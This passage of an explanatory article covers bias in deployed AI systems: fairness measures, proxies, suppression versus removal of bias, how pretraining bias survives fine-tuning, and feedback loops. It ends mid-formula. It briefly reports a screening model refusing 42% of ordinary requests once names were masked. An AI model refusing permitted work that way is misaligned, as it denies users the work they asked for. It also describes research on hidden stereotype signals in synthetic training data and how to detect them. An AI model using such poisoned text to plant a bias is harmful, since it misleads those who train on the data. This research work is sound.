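# Removing entrenched biases and dependencies from deployed AI systems without full retraining

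## What bias, dependency and removal mean

An AI system in everyday use can treat some people worse than others for reasons unrelated to its task. The organisation that runs it may want to correct this without building a new system. Engineers can rewrite the model's instructions, adjust its outputs, alter its internal computations or retrain part of it. These repairs sometimes remove the bias and sometimes only hide it, in which case it can return.

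Software that screens job applications is a good example. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen language models pairs of invented candidates for about 6,000 real job postings. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively white. The model had to say yes or no to a telephone interview for each candidate. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, said yes to white names 2.12 percentage points more often. It gave the two candidates different answers in 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs, and favoured the white candidate in 953 of those. It also favoured men, by 1.92 points. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured white names, and nine leaned towards Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Gao and colleagues note that a US federal judge ruled in June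 2026 that Workday, a large supplier of screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers.

A language model is a mathematical function whose weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that it learns in training. In pretraining, the developer starts with random weights and adjusts them to make the model better at predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later round of training that adapts the model to a purpose, such as following instructions or scoring CVs the way a firm's recruiters used to. After deployment, the weights usually stay the same. To score a CV, the model uses the text and the weights to compute temporary numbers called activations. It does this layer by layer, and the last layer produces the answer. Because the model uses the same weights for every candidate, a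 gap between Black and white names can arise only if the names produce different activations and the weights turn that difference into a different answer.

### Measuring bias

From here on, bias means a systematic difference in how a system treats people or subjects that its stated task does not justify. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's definition is broader and includes problems at every stage from the framing of a task onwards. Quantifying bias requires choosing a measure.

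The simplest is the difference in selection rates. Write $D=1$ if the system selects an applicant and $A$ for the applicant's group. The measure is then

$$P(D=1 \mid A=\text{man}) - P(D=1 \mid A=\text{woman}).$$

This ignores who is qualified. The difference in true positive rates looks only at qualified applicants, $Y=1$, and compares the share of them that the system selects:

$$P(D=1 \mid Y=1, A=\text{man}) - P(D=1 \mid Y=1, A=\text{woman}).$$

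If that difference is zero, the system satisfies equal opportunity. A stricter standard, equalized odds, also requires unqualified applicants to pass at the same rate in both groups. Two hypothetical screeners show how much the measures can differ.

| Screener and group | Applicants | Qualified | Selected | Qualified and selected | Selection rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
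| A, men | 100 | 50 | 30 | 27 | 30% | 54% |
| A, women | 100 | 50 | 30 | 15 | 30% | 30% |
| B, men | 100 | 60 | 45 | 45 | 45% | 75% |
| B, women | 100 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 15% | 75% |

Screener A selects men and women at the same rate but fails equal opportunity by 24 points, because its choices reflect skill among men but are no better than random among women. Screener B satisfies equal opportunity exactly, yet it selects men at three times the rate of women. It would fail the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb used by US regulators under which the lower selection rate should be at least 80% of the higher one.

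A third measure concerns text instead of decisions. Researchers show a model pairs of nearly identical sentences, one stereotyped and one anti-stereotyped. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence the higher probability. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) uses a collection of such pairs called CrowS-Pairs, on which a score closer to 50 is better. A model could score 50 and still select applicants as Screener B does, because the test doesn't involve applicants.

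Even with the formula settled, the result can depend on which output one measures. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made male and female versions of 2,484 CVs with the same work history and asked five models to estimate a salary. On average, every model estimated a salary 1 to 3% higher for the male versions. In Gao and colleagues' yes-or-no test, by contrast, most of the models released since 2024 favoured women. The two studies are not strictly comparable, because the versions in the salary study also differed in wording ("decisive" for men, "empathetic" for women). When Keita and colleagues made the wording identical, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

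People also disagree about which differences are unjustified. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a tool that many US states use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white ones. Its supporters replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate. Both were correct, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* recounts how computer scientists then proved that no imperfect tool can meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. Philosophers have since taken different sides. Hedden holds that a score must mean the same thing for every group, while Babic and Johnson King ask whether the balance between wrongly flagging people and wrongly clearing them shows equal care for each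 group.

Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, concludes that choosing a measure is partly a moral decision. With Screener B, for example, if fewer women are qualified because fewer could get the training, an employer may say that the task justifies the 30-point gap, while a critic may say that the screener is passing on an old exclusion. They can disagree even though the arithmetic is the same, so a figure for bias means little unless the measure is named.

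### Three kinds of dependency

Dependency is reliance that makes change difficult. A model can depend on a feature of its input. In *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025), researchers trained a CV scorer on scores with a built-in gender bias. The scorer learned to link its scores to gender information in the text and reproduced the bias on new CVs. Deleting the applicant's gender does not reliably break such a link, because other features can act as proxies, which are permitted features that carry information about a protected one. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives this as the reason "fairness through unawareness" fails. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) found that hobbies and activities help models infer gender from CVs without names, and that languages are enough to infer ethnicity.

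Programs also depend on each other's outputs, so a repair to one can break another. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) put a privacy filter in front of five screening models that replaced each candidate's name with a placeholder. One of the models, GPT-4o, then refused 42% of the requests, which the researchers attributed to a clash between the placeholder and the model's own safety filter.

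The remaining kind of dependency is the reliance of people and institutions on a system. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which Wilson and colleagues had 528 people screen CVs alongside a simulated AI with racial preferences. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time. Participants in a laboratory could stop following the recommendations without consequence, but an employer that had reorganised its hiring around them would find it much harder to stop.

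### Entrenchment

An entrenched bias persists or returns after ordinary correction, such as a new instruction or a short round of fine-tuning. Entrenchment is separate from the size of the bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, measured an 11-point gap in interview rates in favour of Black candidates in the open model Mistral Small 24B. They used a separate set of simple examples to find the direction along which activations for the two groups differ. Then, without changing any weights, they shifted every activation to the midpoint along that direction while the model ran. Across the four open models they treated this way, the remaining gaps were typically under 1 point and always under 2.5.

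Hoffstedde and colleagues found a much smaller effect. On a ten-point scale, their five models scored CVs with female names 0.16 points higher than the same CVs with male names. When the researchers explicitly told the models to ignore name and gender, the gap went from 0.16 to 0.14, a change well within the range of chance.

These numbers cannot be compared directly, because points on a rating scale and points of interview rate are different units. The Mistral gap was not easy to fix by every method, since it appeared despite anti-bias instructions. The small gap in the Japanese study almost disappeared once the filter removed the names. It seems best to treat entrenchment as relative to a particular correction, since a bias can persist under every instruction and still be corrected by a light edit of the activations. According to *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*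 (2025), biases are entrenched because they originate in pretraining and persist through fine-tuning.

### Suppression and removal

Suppressing a bias hides it under the conditions tested, while removing it means that no one can readily recover it from what remains. A model's outputs alone may not show which has happened, as *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) demonstrates with toy networks. After suppression, one network's output scored 0.503 at detecting the suppressed feature, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Restoring a single saved parameter raised the score to 0.946. The same step recovered much less in a deeper network, where the score reached only 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression.

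Three tests help to tell suppression from removal: rewording the prompt, training the model further, and looking for the attribute in the activations. For example, an operator who has only told a screening model to ignore gender could use these tests to check whether the bias is still there.

Karvonen and Marks ran the wording test on instructions of this sort. With a short, bare prompt, four different anti-bias instructions brought the gaps close to zero. When the researchers added details a real employer might include, such as a company name, a location and text from its careers page, racial gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in three commercial models. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gender gaps followed a similar pattern but were generally smaller. The models'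 written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so it didn't help reveal the bias.

An instruction changes no weights, so whatever produced the gap is still there. Further training can build on it, and the gap can return if someone deletes the instruction. Some repairs that do change weights are nearly as shallow. *BiasFlow* (2026) examines classifiers that detect blond hair in a biased set of celebrity photographs, including one whose repair mainly corrects the final decision step. After 30 more passes over the original biased data, this classifier was right only 43.7% of the time on the group it served worst, below the 50% expected from a coin toss. With an added constraint on the deeper layers, the figure was 63.5%.

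Checking the activations requires a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict an attribute from them. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) told a model to avoid a concept and kept only the answers in which it succeeded. Their probes still detected the concept, and more strongly than when the prompt had never raised it. The effect also appeared when the instruction described the concept only indirectly, so it did not depend on the instruction naming the concept. The study tested general concepts rather than gender in CVs, so applying the result to the screening model is an inference, but it seems safe because the CV supplies a name anyway.

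A positive probe does not prove bias, though. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), a probe identified the gender of the name at the end of a message with about 72% accuracy, yet the names had no effect on the model's outputs. A positive probe does show that the model still has information a bias could draw on, which rules out a claim that the attribute is gone. Telling the model to ignore gender therefore suppresses the bias at best, and it barely did so in Hoffstedde and colleagues' trial.

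### Why operators avoid full retraining

Full retraining means assembling corrected data, pretraining again from random weights, and repeating all later fine-tuning and testing. Even if this would remove the bias, operators have reasons to avoid it, including expense. In *RobustDebias*, Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) describe pretraining as costly and earlier attempts to remove bias at that stage as unworkable for large models, so they intervene during fine-tuning instead. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) recommends post-processing for systems already in use because it avoids expensive retraining by changing a model's outputs but not its weights.

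Replacing a model also makes its old test results obsolete. In Gao and colleagues' figures for three OpenAI models, the 2023 model favoured white names by 2.12 points, a 2024 model favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and one from March 2026 showed no detectable gap. New York City law requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and an employer there could hardly rely on the audit of a model it had since replaced.

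Many operators could not retrain their models even if they wanted to. A firm that uses GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini through the provider's interface has neither the weights nor the training data. Hoffstedde and colleagues say such a firm has few remedies, which include giving the model instructions and filtering names out of the text before sending it. A firm that runs an open-weight model such as Llama has the weights, but usually not the training data.

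## How bias enters a model's weights and survives fine-tuning

A firm that downloads an open-weight model also gets the associations that pretraining left in its weights. Training adjusts weights to reduce prediction error, and any feature that tends to accompany the right answer helps reduce that error, even if it is unrelated to the task.

The standard example is a classifier that has to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Suppose half the training photographs show waterbirds, and 95% of the birds of each kind appear against their usual background, water or land. A classifier that ignores the bird and uses only the background will be right 95% of the time. To see why training leads there, write $y=1$ for a waterbird and $y=0$ for a landbird, $b=+1$ for water and $b=-1$ for land, and $p$ for the classifier's current estimate of the probability that the bird is a waterbird. In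 a simple logistic classifier, each training step changes the weight on the background in proportion to the average of

$$(y-p)\,b.$$

At the start $p=\tfrac12$ for every photograph, so the average is $\tfrac12(0.95-0.05)=0.45$. If the classifier at this point can read the bird's shape correctly in only 80% of photographs, the same calculation for shape gives 0.30, so the weight on the background grows faster. As that weight grows, $y-p$ shrinks on the 95% of photographs where the background gives the right answer, and only the other 5% still push the classifier towards using the shape.

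A classifier trained on photographs of ducks by lakes and pheasants in fields can learn to use the background as a shortcut. People may not notice this while new photographs resemble the training photographs. If the backgrounds were swapped, a classifier that used only the background would get every bird wrong.

Language models pick up associations in much the same way. Pretraining minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(x_N \mid x_0,\dots,x_{N-1})\right],$$

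which is the model's average surprise at the next word, given the words before it. If "she" comes next in 90% of the training sentences of a certain form about nurses, the loss is lowest when the model gives "she" a probability of 90%. That is an accurate summary of the text. It becomes a bias when the same association affects a judgement about a particular nurse.

### When the associations form

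*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured stereotypes in more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Many came from OLMo 2, a family of open models. The table gives CrowS-Pairs scores, adjusted for sentence length, for the smallest OLMo 2 model, which has one billion weights. A score above 50 means the model favoured the stereotyped sentence more often than not.

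| Stage of training | All pairs | Gender | Race | Nationality | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 46.1 | 56.9 | 52.6 | 38.4 | 20.7 |
| 0.5% of pretraining | 54.9 | 59.7 | 55.5 | 46.3 | 34.2 |
| 7% of pretraining | 58.1 | 63.4 | 58.5 | 50.9 | 43.2 |
| End of pretraining | 59.7 | 64.7 | 59.5 | 53.2 | 43.2 |
| End of mid-training (a shorter stage before fine-tuning) | 59.8 | 62.2 | 60.0 | 53.2 | 43.2 |
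| After all fine-tuning | 59.7 | 65.6 | 56.3 | 57.9 | 44.1 |

Most of the rise in the bias score came in the first 7% of pretraining, when the model was also learning language in general. Fine-tuning did not change the overall score, although the score for race fell and the score for nationality rose by ten pairs out of 216.

The network in the first row has random weights and so no associations, yet it gave the stereotyped sentence the higher probability in only 21% of the religion pairs, presumably because the sentences differ in length and wording. A score of 50 is therefore not a reliable sign of neutrality. Training moved the religion score 23 points in the stereotyped direction, to 44, although 44 on its own would suggest a mildly anti-stereotyped model.

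To find out whether the stereotypes came from the text, Yahia and colleagues counted how often words occurred near each other in samples of the pretraining data. Their measure was pointwise mutual information,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(u,v)=\log_2\frac{P(u,v)}{P(u)\,P(v)},$$

which is 0 if two words occur together as often as chance would predict and 1 if they do so twice as often. One pair of sentences calls Italy full of lazy people or full of diligent people. For each such pair, the researchers subtracted the PMI of the country and the anti-stereotyped word from that of the country and the stereotyped one. At the start of training this difference had no relation to the model's choices. From step 2,000 onwards the two correlated, even after the researchers allowed for word frequency and sentence length. The correlation does not prove that the word counts caused the stereotypes, but its timing fits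 that explanation well.

Changes to pretraining affected some bias scores more than others. Ten runs of a smaller model differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Their overall CrowS-Pairs scores varied by 3.9 points, but their scores on physical appearance varied by 19.4. Leaving Reddit out of one training collection brought gender scores closer to 50 on both of the study's sentence tests, while race scores rose on one and fell on the other.

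Yahia and colleagues also looked inside three small models before and after fine-tuning. They added noise to the numbers encoding the group word, such as "Italy", which disrupted the model's preference between the two sentences. Then they restored the original activation at one word and one layer and measured how much of the preference came back:

$$\frac{\text{restored}-\text{noisy}}{\text{original}-\text{noisy}}.$$

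A value of 1 means the preference is fully restored. The same words and layers mattered before and after fine-tuning. Activations transplanted from a pretrained model into its fine-tuned version, or vice versa, restored about as much of the preference as the receiving model's own activations did. So fine-tuning seems to have preserved how the model links a group word to a stereotype, at least in models of 1 to 1.5 billion weights.

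### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested how the same pretrained model turns out under different fine-tuning. Following one model through training cannot show this, so they used a method they call cross-tuning. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of instructions with example answers: Tulu-2, which developers had used to fine-tune OLMo, and Flan, which developers had used for T5. They used three random seeds per combination, making twelve models. If bias comes from the fine-tuning data, models fine-tuned on the same set should resemble each other, whereas if it comes from pretraining, the resemblance should be between models that share a pretrained starting point.

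The researchers tested 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement of the kind psychologists study in people. For most of them, they compared the model's answers to a neutral question with and without an added detail that should not matter. To test anchoring, for example, they asked what share of a budget the model would allocate, with or without first asking whether it would allocate more than 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias and a positive score means a bias in the usual human direction.

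Each model thus had a list of 32 scores, and Itzhak and colleagues measured how well the lists fell into groups. For one model, let $a$ be its average distance from the others in its group and $b$ its average distance from the models in the other group. The silhouette score is the average over all models of

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

and it approaches 1 when the groups are compact and far apart. Grouping by pretrained model gave 0.104, grouping by fine-tuning data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. Six models that other developers had made from Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, using Tulu-2 or another set, showed the same pattern.

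Belief bias, which means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, is a clear example. On valid arguments, OLMo's average belief-bias score was −0.20 after fine-tuning on Tulu-2 and −0.23 after fine-tuning on Flan. T5's averages were 0.08 and 0.10, respectively. The sign of the score depended on the pretrained model, and the choice of fine-tuning data made almost no difference.

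The pretrained model accounts for more of the pattern than the fine-tuning data does, but the silhouette score of 0.104 is low and the groups overlap heavily. Scores for single biases also vary a good deal by chance. T5 models trained on the same Flan data scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 for favouring one's own group. OLMo and T5 differ in design and size as well as in pretraining text, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the text. The second comparison is useful because Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B are closer in size.

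The evidence on social bias is indirect. Stereotyping was one of the 32 biases, but it hardly appeared, with averages between −0.06 and 0.02 in the four combinations. Yahia and colleagues provide better evidence on stereotypes, and they reached a similar conclusion by a different method.

### Biases that fine-tuning creates or reverses

Itzhak and colleagues' measurements also provide the main opposing evidence. They compared the pretrained models with the versions that the models' developers had originally fine-tuned.

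| Bias | OLMo, pretrained | OLMo, fine-tuned | T5, pretrained | T5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for certain outcomes | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Before fine-tuning, only one of the six scores differed significantly from zero. Afterwards all six did, and two of OLMo's scores were in the opposite direction from the human bias. Fine-tuning appears to have created these biases.

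Itzhak and colleagues explain this by proposing that pretraining puts a latent bias into the weights and fine-tuning brings it out. This is plausible because the pretrained models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge (28.6% for OLMo and 23.0% for T5). A model that can barely answer questions will show little bias in its answers, whatever its weights contain. But nobody measured the latent bias directly, and a near-zero bias score is equally consistent with there being no latent bias.

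Some biases also reversed in the cross-tuned models. OLMo showed loss aversion, weighing losses more heavily than equal gains, with all three seeds on Tulu-2 (average 0.19) and the opposite with all three on Flan (average −0.09). With 32 biases to choose from, a few such cases could arise by chance. The experiment may also understate what heavier fine-tuning can do. To save computing, the researchers cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Their T5 models reached only 0.10 on belief bias for valid arguments, a fifth of the original Flan-T5's 0.50.

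Fine-tuning on biased data can teach a model that bias, as happened with the CV scorer that researchers trained on gender-biased scores. Decisions may also change while the underlying associations stay the same. In Gao and colleagues' hiring test, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names and many later models favoured Black ones. The test compared whole models, so it cannot show which stage of training caused the difference, but it does show that stable stereotype scores on sentence pairs do not guarantee stable hiring decisions. Pretraining seems to supply most of the associations, and fine-tuning has considerable influence over which of them affect an answer and in which direction.

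### Elasticity

The effects of pretraining might outlast those of fine-tuning simply because pretraining uses far more data. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea into a theorem. It defines alignment as fine-tuning that brings a model's behaviour into line with human intentions, and elasticity as an aligned model's tendency to return towards its pretrained behaviour during further training.

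Training a language model can be described as compression. A model that gives the next word a probability $p$ can be used to store that word in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a word with probability one half takes one bit and a word with probability one eighth takes three. Lower prediction error therefore means that the text takes fewer bits to store. In one simplified account, a dataset is a branching tree of possible texts, and a model stores only the top layers of the tree, with larger models storing more layers. When several datasets share one model in this account, the model's probabilities are an average of the datasets' probabilities, weighted by dataset size, so the largest dataset dominates.

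Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the much smaller alignment data, and $D_3$ a still smaller set that someone adds later. Write $k=|D_1|/|D_2|$, $l=|D_3|/|D_2|$, and $\gamma_i$ for a normalised measure of how the model compresses $D_i$. The theorem is

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "in proportion to, up to a constant factor". If the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, a little new data changes the model's fit to the alignment data on the order of 10,000 times as fast.

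Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. Pulling on the pair stretches the stiff spring less than the soft one, because stiffness times stretch is the same for both. Stiffness corresponds to the size of a dataset, and stretch to the change in distance between the model's distribution and that dataset's.

The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the datasets are independent and that the probabilities in their trees follow a Pareto distribution with the same parameters for each dataset. In such a distribution, a few texts are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues call the Pareto assumption the theory's main limitation.

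The theorem also describes a model that trains on all three datasets at once, whereas real fine-tuning comes after pretraining, when recent data may affect the model more than their size suggests. The direction of the effect is also unclear. Ji and colleagues define $\gamma_i$ as a constant minus the code length, so an increase should mean better compression, but they interpret it as worse compression. The claim that alignment degrades first therefore depends mainly on the experiments.

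The researchers first tested what they call resistance. They fine-tuned three Llama models and saved each at three points, then trained earlier versions on text from later ones (forwards) and later versions on text from earlier ones (backwards). Training backwards gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. For Llama2-7B on one set of instructions, the losses between the first and last versions were 0.167 backwards and 0.235 forwards, but some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. Loss also depends on how predictable the text is, so a lower loss is not conclusive evidence of a pull towards the old behaviour.

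The second experiment, on rebound, is more persuasive. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models trained on more of the positive or safe examples scored better at first, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. The effect remained when the researchers reversed the order and trained on negative reviews first.

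These experiments did not measure social bias, and their further training deliberately opposed the earlier training. Fine-tuning a debiased model on ordinary company documents is a milder intervention. Elasticity also pulls a model towards its pretrained behaviour, whether or not that behaviour was biased. T5's belief bias was close to zero before fine-tuning, so a return to pretrained behaviour would reduce it. The argument applies best to a stereotype that is common in the pretraining text and that a developer has tried to correct with a few thousand examples. Even then, the experiments give a reason to test for the bias again after further training, but they do not yet show that it will return.

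### Inheritance from a base model

Most firms build products on a model that someone else pretrained, and those products can inherit its biases. Leybovich (2026), in *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias*, reports the company Hirundo's tests of 17 decision models, small models that determine what an AI system may answer, search for or do. All 17 use Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Hirundo wrote 496 pairs of requests, one about China and the other about a comparable event, person or group elsewhere, and had each model rate on a 100-point scale how strongly it would restrict each request. A model from Perplexity rated the requests about China 16.0 points higher on average, and one called d3 rated them 23.1 points higher. The gap was −0.2 for an OpenAI decision model and 5.1 for one from Google.

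Leybovich attributes the bias to Qwen, not to the vendors' own data. Updating the Qwen part of each model shrank the gap by 46 to 82% in the 16 models where the gap was sizeable, which supports a large role for Qwen. But models with the same base differed widely. Two that use Qwen3.5-2B had gaps of 1.3 and 11.0 points, and those that use Qwen3.8-27B had gaps from 10.1 to 23.1 points. The vendors' training, or the prompts and settings they supply, must have caused some of the difference. Hirundo makes the update and also wrote the test, so these figures need independent confirmation.

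### Inheritance through synthetic text

A model can also pick up bias from model-written text, which developers increasingly use for fine-tuning. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mixtures of real text and its own output, which made up 0, 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the total. For gender, they used 3,600 short biographies of people in six professions, and the real biographies covered equal numbers of men and women. Some prompts for the synthetic biographies gave a gender, an age and a culture, some gave only a name, some asked for the better of two people, and a neutral one gave only the profession.

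For every prompt and share, the model became better at identifying men's professions from their biographies and worse at identifying women's. It recommended higher salaries for both, but the increase was larger for men with nearly every kind of prompt. The neutral prompt produced more women than men in most of the professions, so a shortage of women in the synthetic text does not explain these differences, at least for that prompt. The gap in recommended salaries widened over several rounds of such training.

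For culture, the results depended on the task. With 10 or 20% synthetic text, the model generally improved at tasks such as detecting spam and offensive language. It got worse at tasks closer to prejudice, such as detecting misogyny or homophobia, and more so as the share of synthetic text rose.

Li and colleagues then ran a larger test on GPT-4o-mini with 89,600 biographies, half of them synthetic, and the effect reversed. Recommended salaries fell for men and rose for women, and the model chose men less often. The researchers suggest that earlier fairness training had left GPT-4o-mini favouring women and that the synthetic text strengthened that bias. If so, a model's own text reinforces whatever bias the model already has, and developers cannot assume that this bias matches the familiar stereotype.

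One remedy they tried was to mask words that name a group. It helped most when only 5% of the text was synthetic and less as the share grew. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, give a reason why removing such words may not be enough. They deliberately misaligned models, instructed them to hold a particular stereotype, and had them write stories, computer code and solutions to mathematical problems. They then filtered out every text that mentioned the group, even indirectly, and fine-tuned ordinary models on what remained.

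They tested the results with BBQ, a set of questions about people in which the right answer is "unknown" because the context leaves the matter open. Their score combines how often a model picks the stereotyped answer with how often it fails to answer "unknown":

$$\text{score}=\text{bias}\times(1-\text{accuracy})\times 100.$$

After training on the stories, the average score rose by 25.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 19.5 for Mistral-7B and 16.4 for OLMo-2-7B. Training on code raised it less, by 15.8, 2.5 and 5.5 points respectively. These are the highest values each model reached during training, so they overstate the typical effect. Training on mathematics raised no score by more than 2.5 points, perhaps because a solution leaves little room for variation in style. The increase was also specific to the stereotyped group. When the stereotype concerned Muslims, Llama's score rose by 31.7 points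 for Muslims and fell by an average of 3.0 for other religious groups.

Cho and colleagues attribute this to an accumulation of weak signals. Instructing a model to hold a stereotype makes some harmless phrasings slightly more likely than others in the stories it writes. The effect isn't visible in any single story, but training on thousands of them shifts the weights in a consistent direction. The shift is larger when the model being trained comes from the same family as the model that wrote the stories. Mistral's score rose by 19.3 points after training on text from its own family and by 6.6 after training on text from Llama, while OLMo's rose by 13.5 with its own family's text and fell by 2.7 with Llama's.

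Pretraining still appears to limit the effect of such text. When the researchers reversed the stereotype, for example from "lazy" to "diligent" for poor people, the share of answers that a judging model rated as biased rose by 2.4 to 4.6 percentage points, compared with 26.4 to 61.6 points for the common stereotypes. Cho and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that fine-tuning can add a new bias but works far better when the model has already learned the association in pretraining.

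Ordinary synthetic text had no such effect. Stories from a writer that was neither misaligned nor instructed to hold a stereotype raised Llama's average score by only 0.9 points. In a separate comparison, text from a writer that the researchers had not misaligned lowered the score by 3.4 points for stories and 7.9 for code. These results seem to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that the same Llama model's own text widened gender gaps, but both could be true. The BBQ score improves whenever a model answers "unknown" more often, and a model could do that and still recommend higher salaries for men.

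Cho and colleagues also tried to detect the hidden signal before training. They checked whether a dataset's texts became more probable when a model was given the stereotype than when it was given unrelated sentences of the same form. This check flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 clean ones. It works only if the developer knows which stereotype to look for, and it flagged just one of the six datasets that carried the gender stereotype.

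## Feedback loops that strengthen bias after deployment

A deployed system's decisions can change the data it later learns from, creating a feedback loop. For example, a lender finds out whether an applicant will repay a loan only if it grants one. If its model wrongly rejects most people from one neighbourhood, the lender sees few repayments from there that could reveal the mistake, and the next version of the model learns from records with the same gap.

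*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann et al., 2023) distinguishes five kinds of feedback loop by what the decision changes.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes before the system | Speech recognition works badly for non-native speakers, who stop using it, so new recordings come mostly from native speakers |
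| Individual | People's actual attributes | A news feed shifts its readers' political opinions |
| Feature | The measurements the model sees | A borrower who receives a loan and repays it gets a higher credit score |
| Outcome | The result the model is trying to predict | A lender charges a risky borrower more interest, which makes default more likely |
| Model | The data for retraining | An employer learns how well people work only if it hired them |

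Sampling and model loops can make the data less representative of the population. Individual loops change people, so even accurate data may record the effects of earlier unfair decisions. Feature and outcome loops change how well the recorded values measure the attribute of interest. A single lender can have all five loops at once. Applicants may also react strategically, such as by opening several lines of credit to improve their scores without becoming more able to repay.

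Feedback loops do not always make bias worse. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users in two groups that decides whether to recommend a particular video. In the sampling version, users who did not get the recommendation left, and newcomers joined each group in proportion to its current size. The group less interested in the video shrank from 504 users to 89 over 10,000 steps. In the feature version, both groups were equally interested, but the platform at first underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. New clicks gave it accurate information about that group, and the error shrank to roughly zero within 50,000 steps. Correcting a mistake seems to depend largely on whether the system keeps receiving good data about the people it has misjudged.

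### Patrols that follow their own records

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to decide where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process with an urn of coloured balls, in which each ball is a crime record and each colour a district. The model has one officer and two districts, A and B. Each day the officer visits one district, with a probability equal to its share of the records. If the officer discovers a crime there, the police add a record for that district. The unvisited district gains no record.

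Suppose that crime is equally common in both districts, but that the records start at 6 for A and 4 for B. The next discovered crime will be in A with probability 0.6, which would give A 7 of the 11 records. Otherwise A will have 6 of 11. Its expected share is therefore

$$0.6\times\frac{7}{11}+0.4\times\frac{6}{11}=\frac{6.6}{11}=0.6.$$

The same is true for any numbers of records $a$ and $b$:

$$\frac{a}{a+b}\cdot\frac{a+1}{a+b+1}+\frac{b}{a+b}\cdot\frac{a}{a+b+1}=\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

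A's expected share of the records stays at 0.6 however long the police collect data. In any one city, the share fluctuates and then settles at a value drawn at random from a beta distribution with parameters 6 and 4, which has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.15. In roughly a quarter of cases, B ends up with more than half of the records. Whichever district ends up with more, the split doesn't reflect the amount of crime. An officer who chose the district by tossing a fair coin would collect about as many records in A as in B and would learn that the two have similar amounts of crime.

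If the crime rates differ even slightly, the patrols all end up in one place. Let a visit to A uncover a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. When A has a share $s$ of the records, the probability that the next record comes from A is

$$\frac{0.10\,s}{0.10\,s+0.11\,(1-s)},$$

which is less than $s$ unless $s$ is 0 or 1. At $s=0.6$, for example, it is 0.577. A's share therefore tends to fall from any starting point, and Ensign and colleagues prove that it approaches zero. B eventually gets every patrol, whereas a division in proportion to crime would give it 52%.

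Their correction is to discard some of the crimes that patrols discover. The police keep a record from A with a probability equal to B's share of the patrols, and vice versa. With crime rates $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$, the probabilities of adding a record on a given day become

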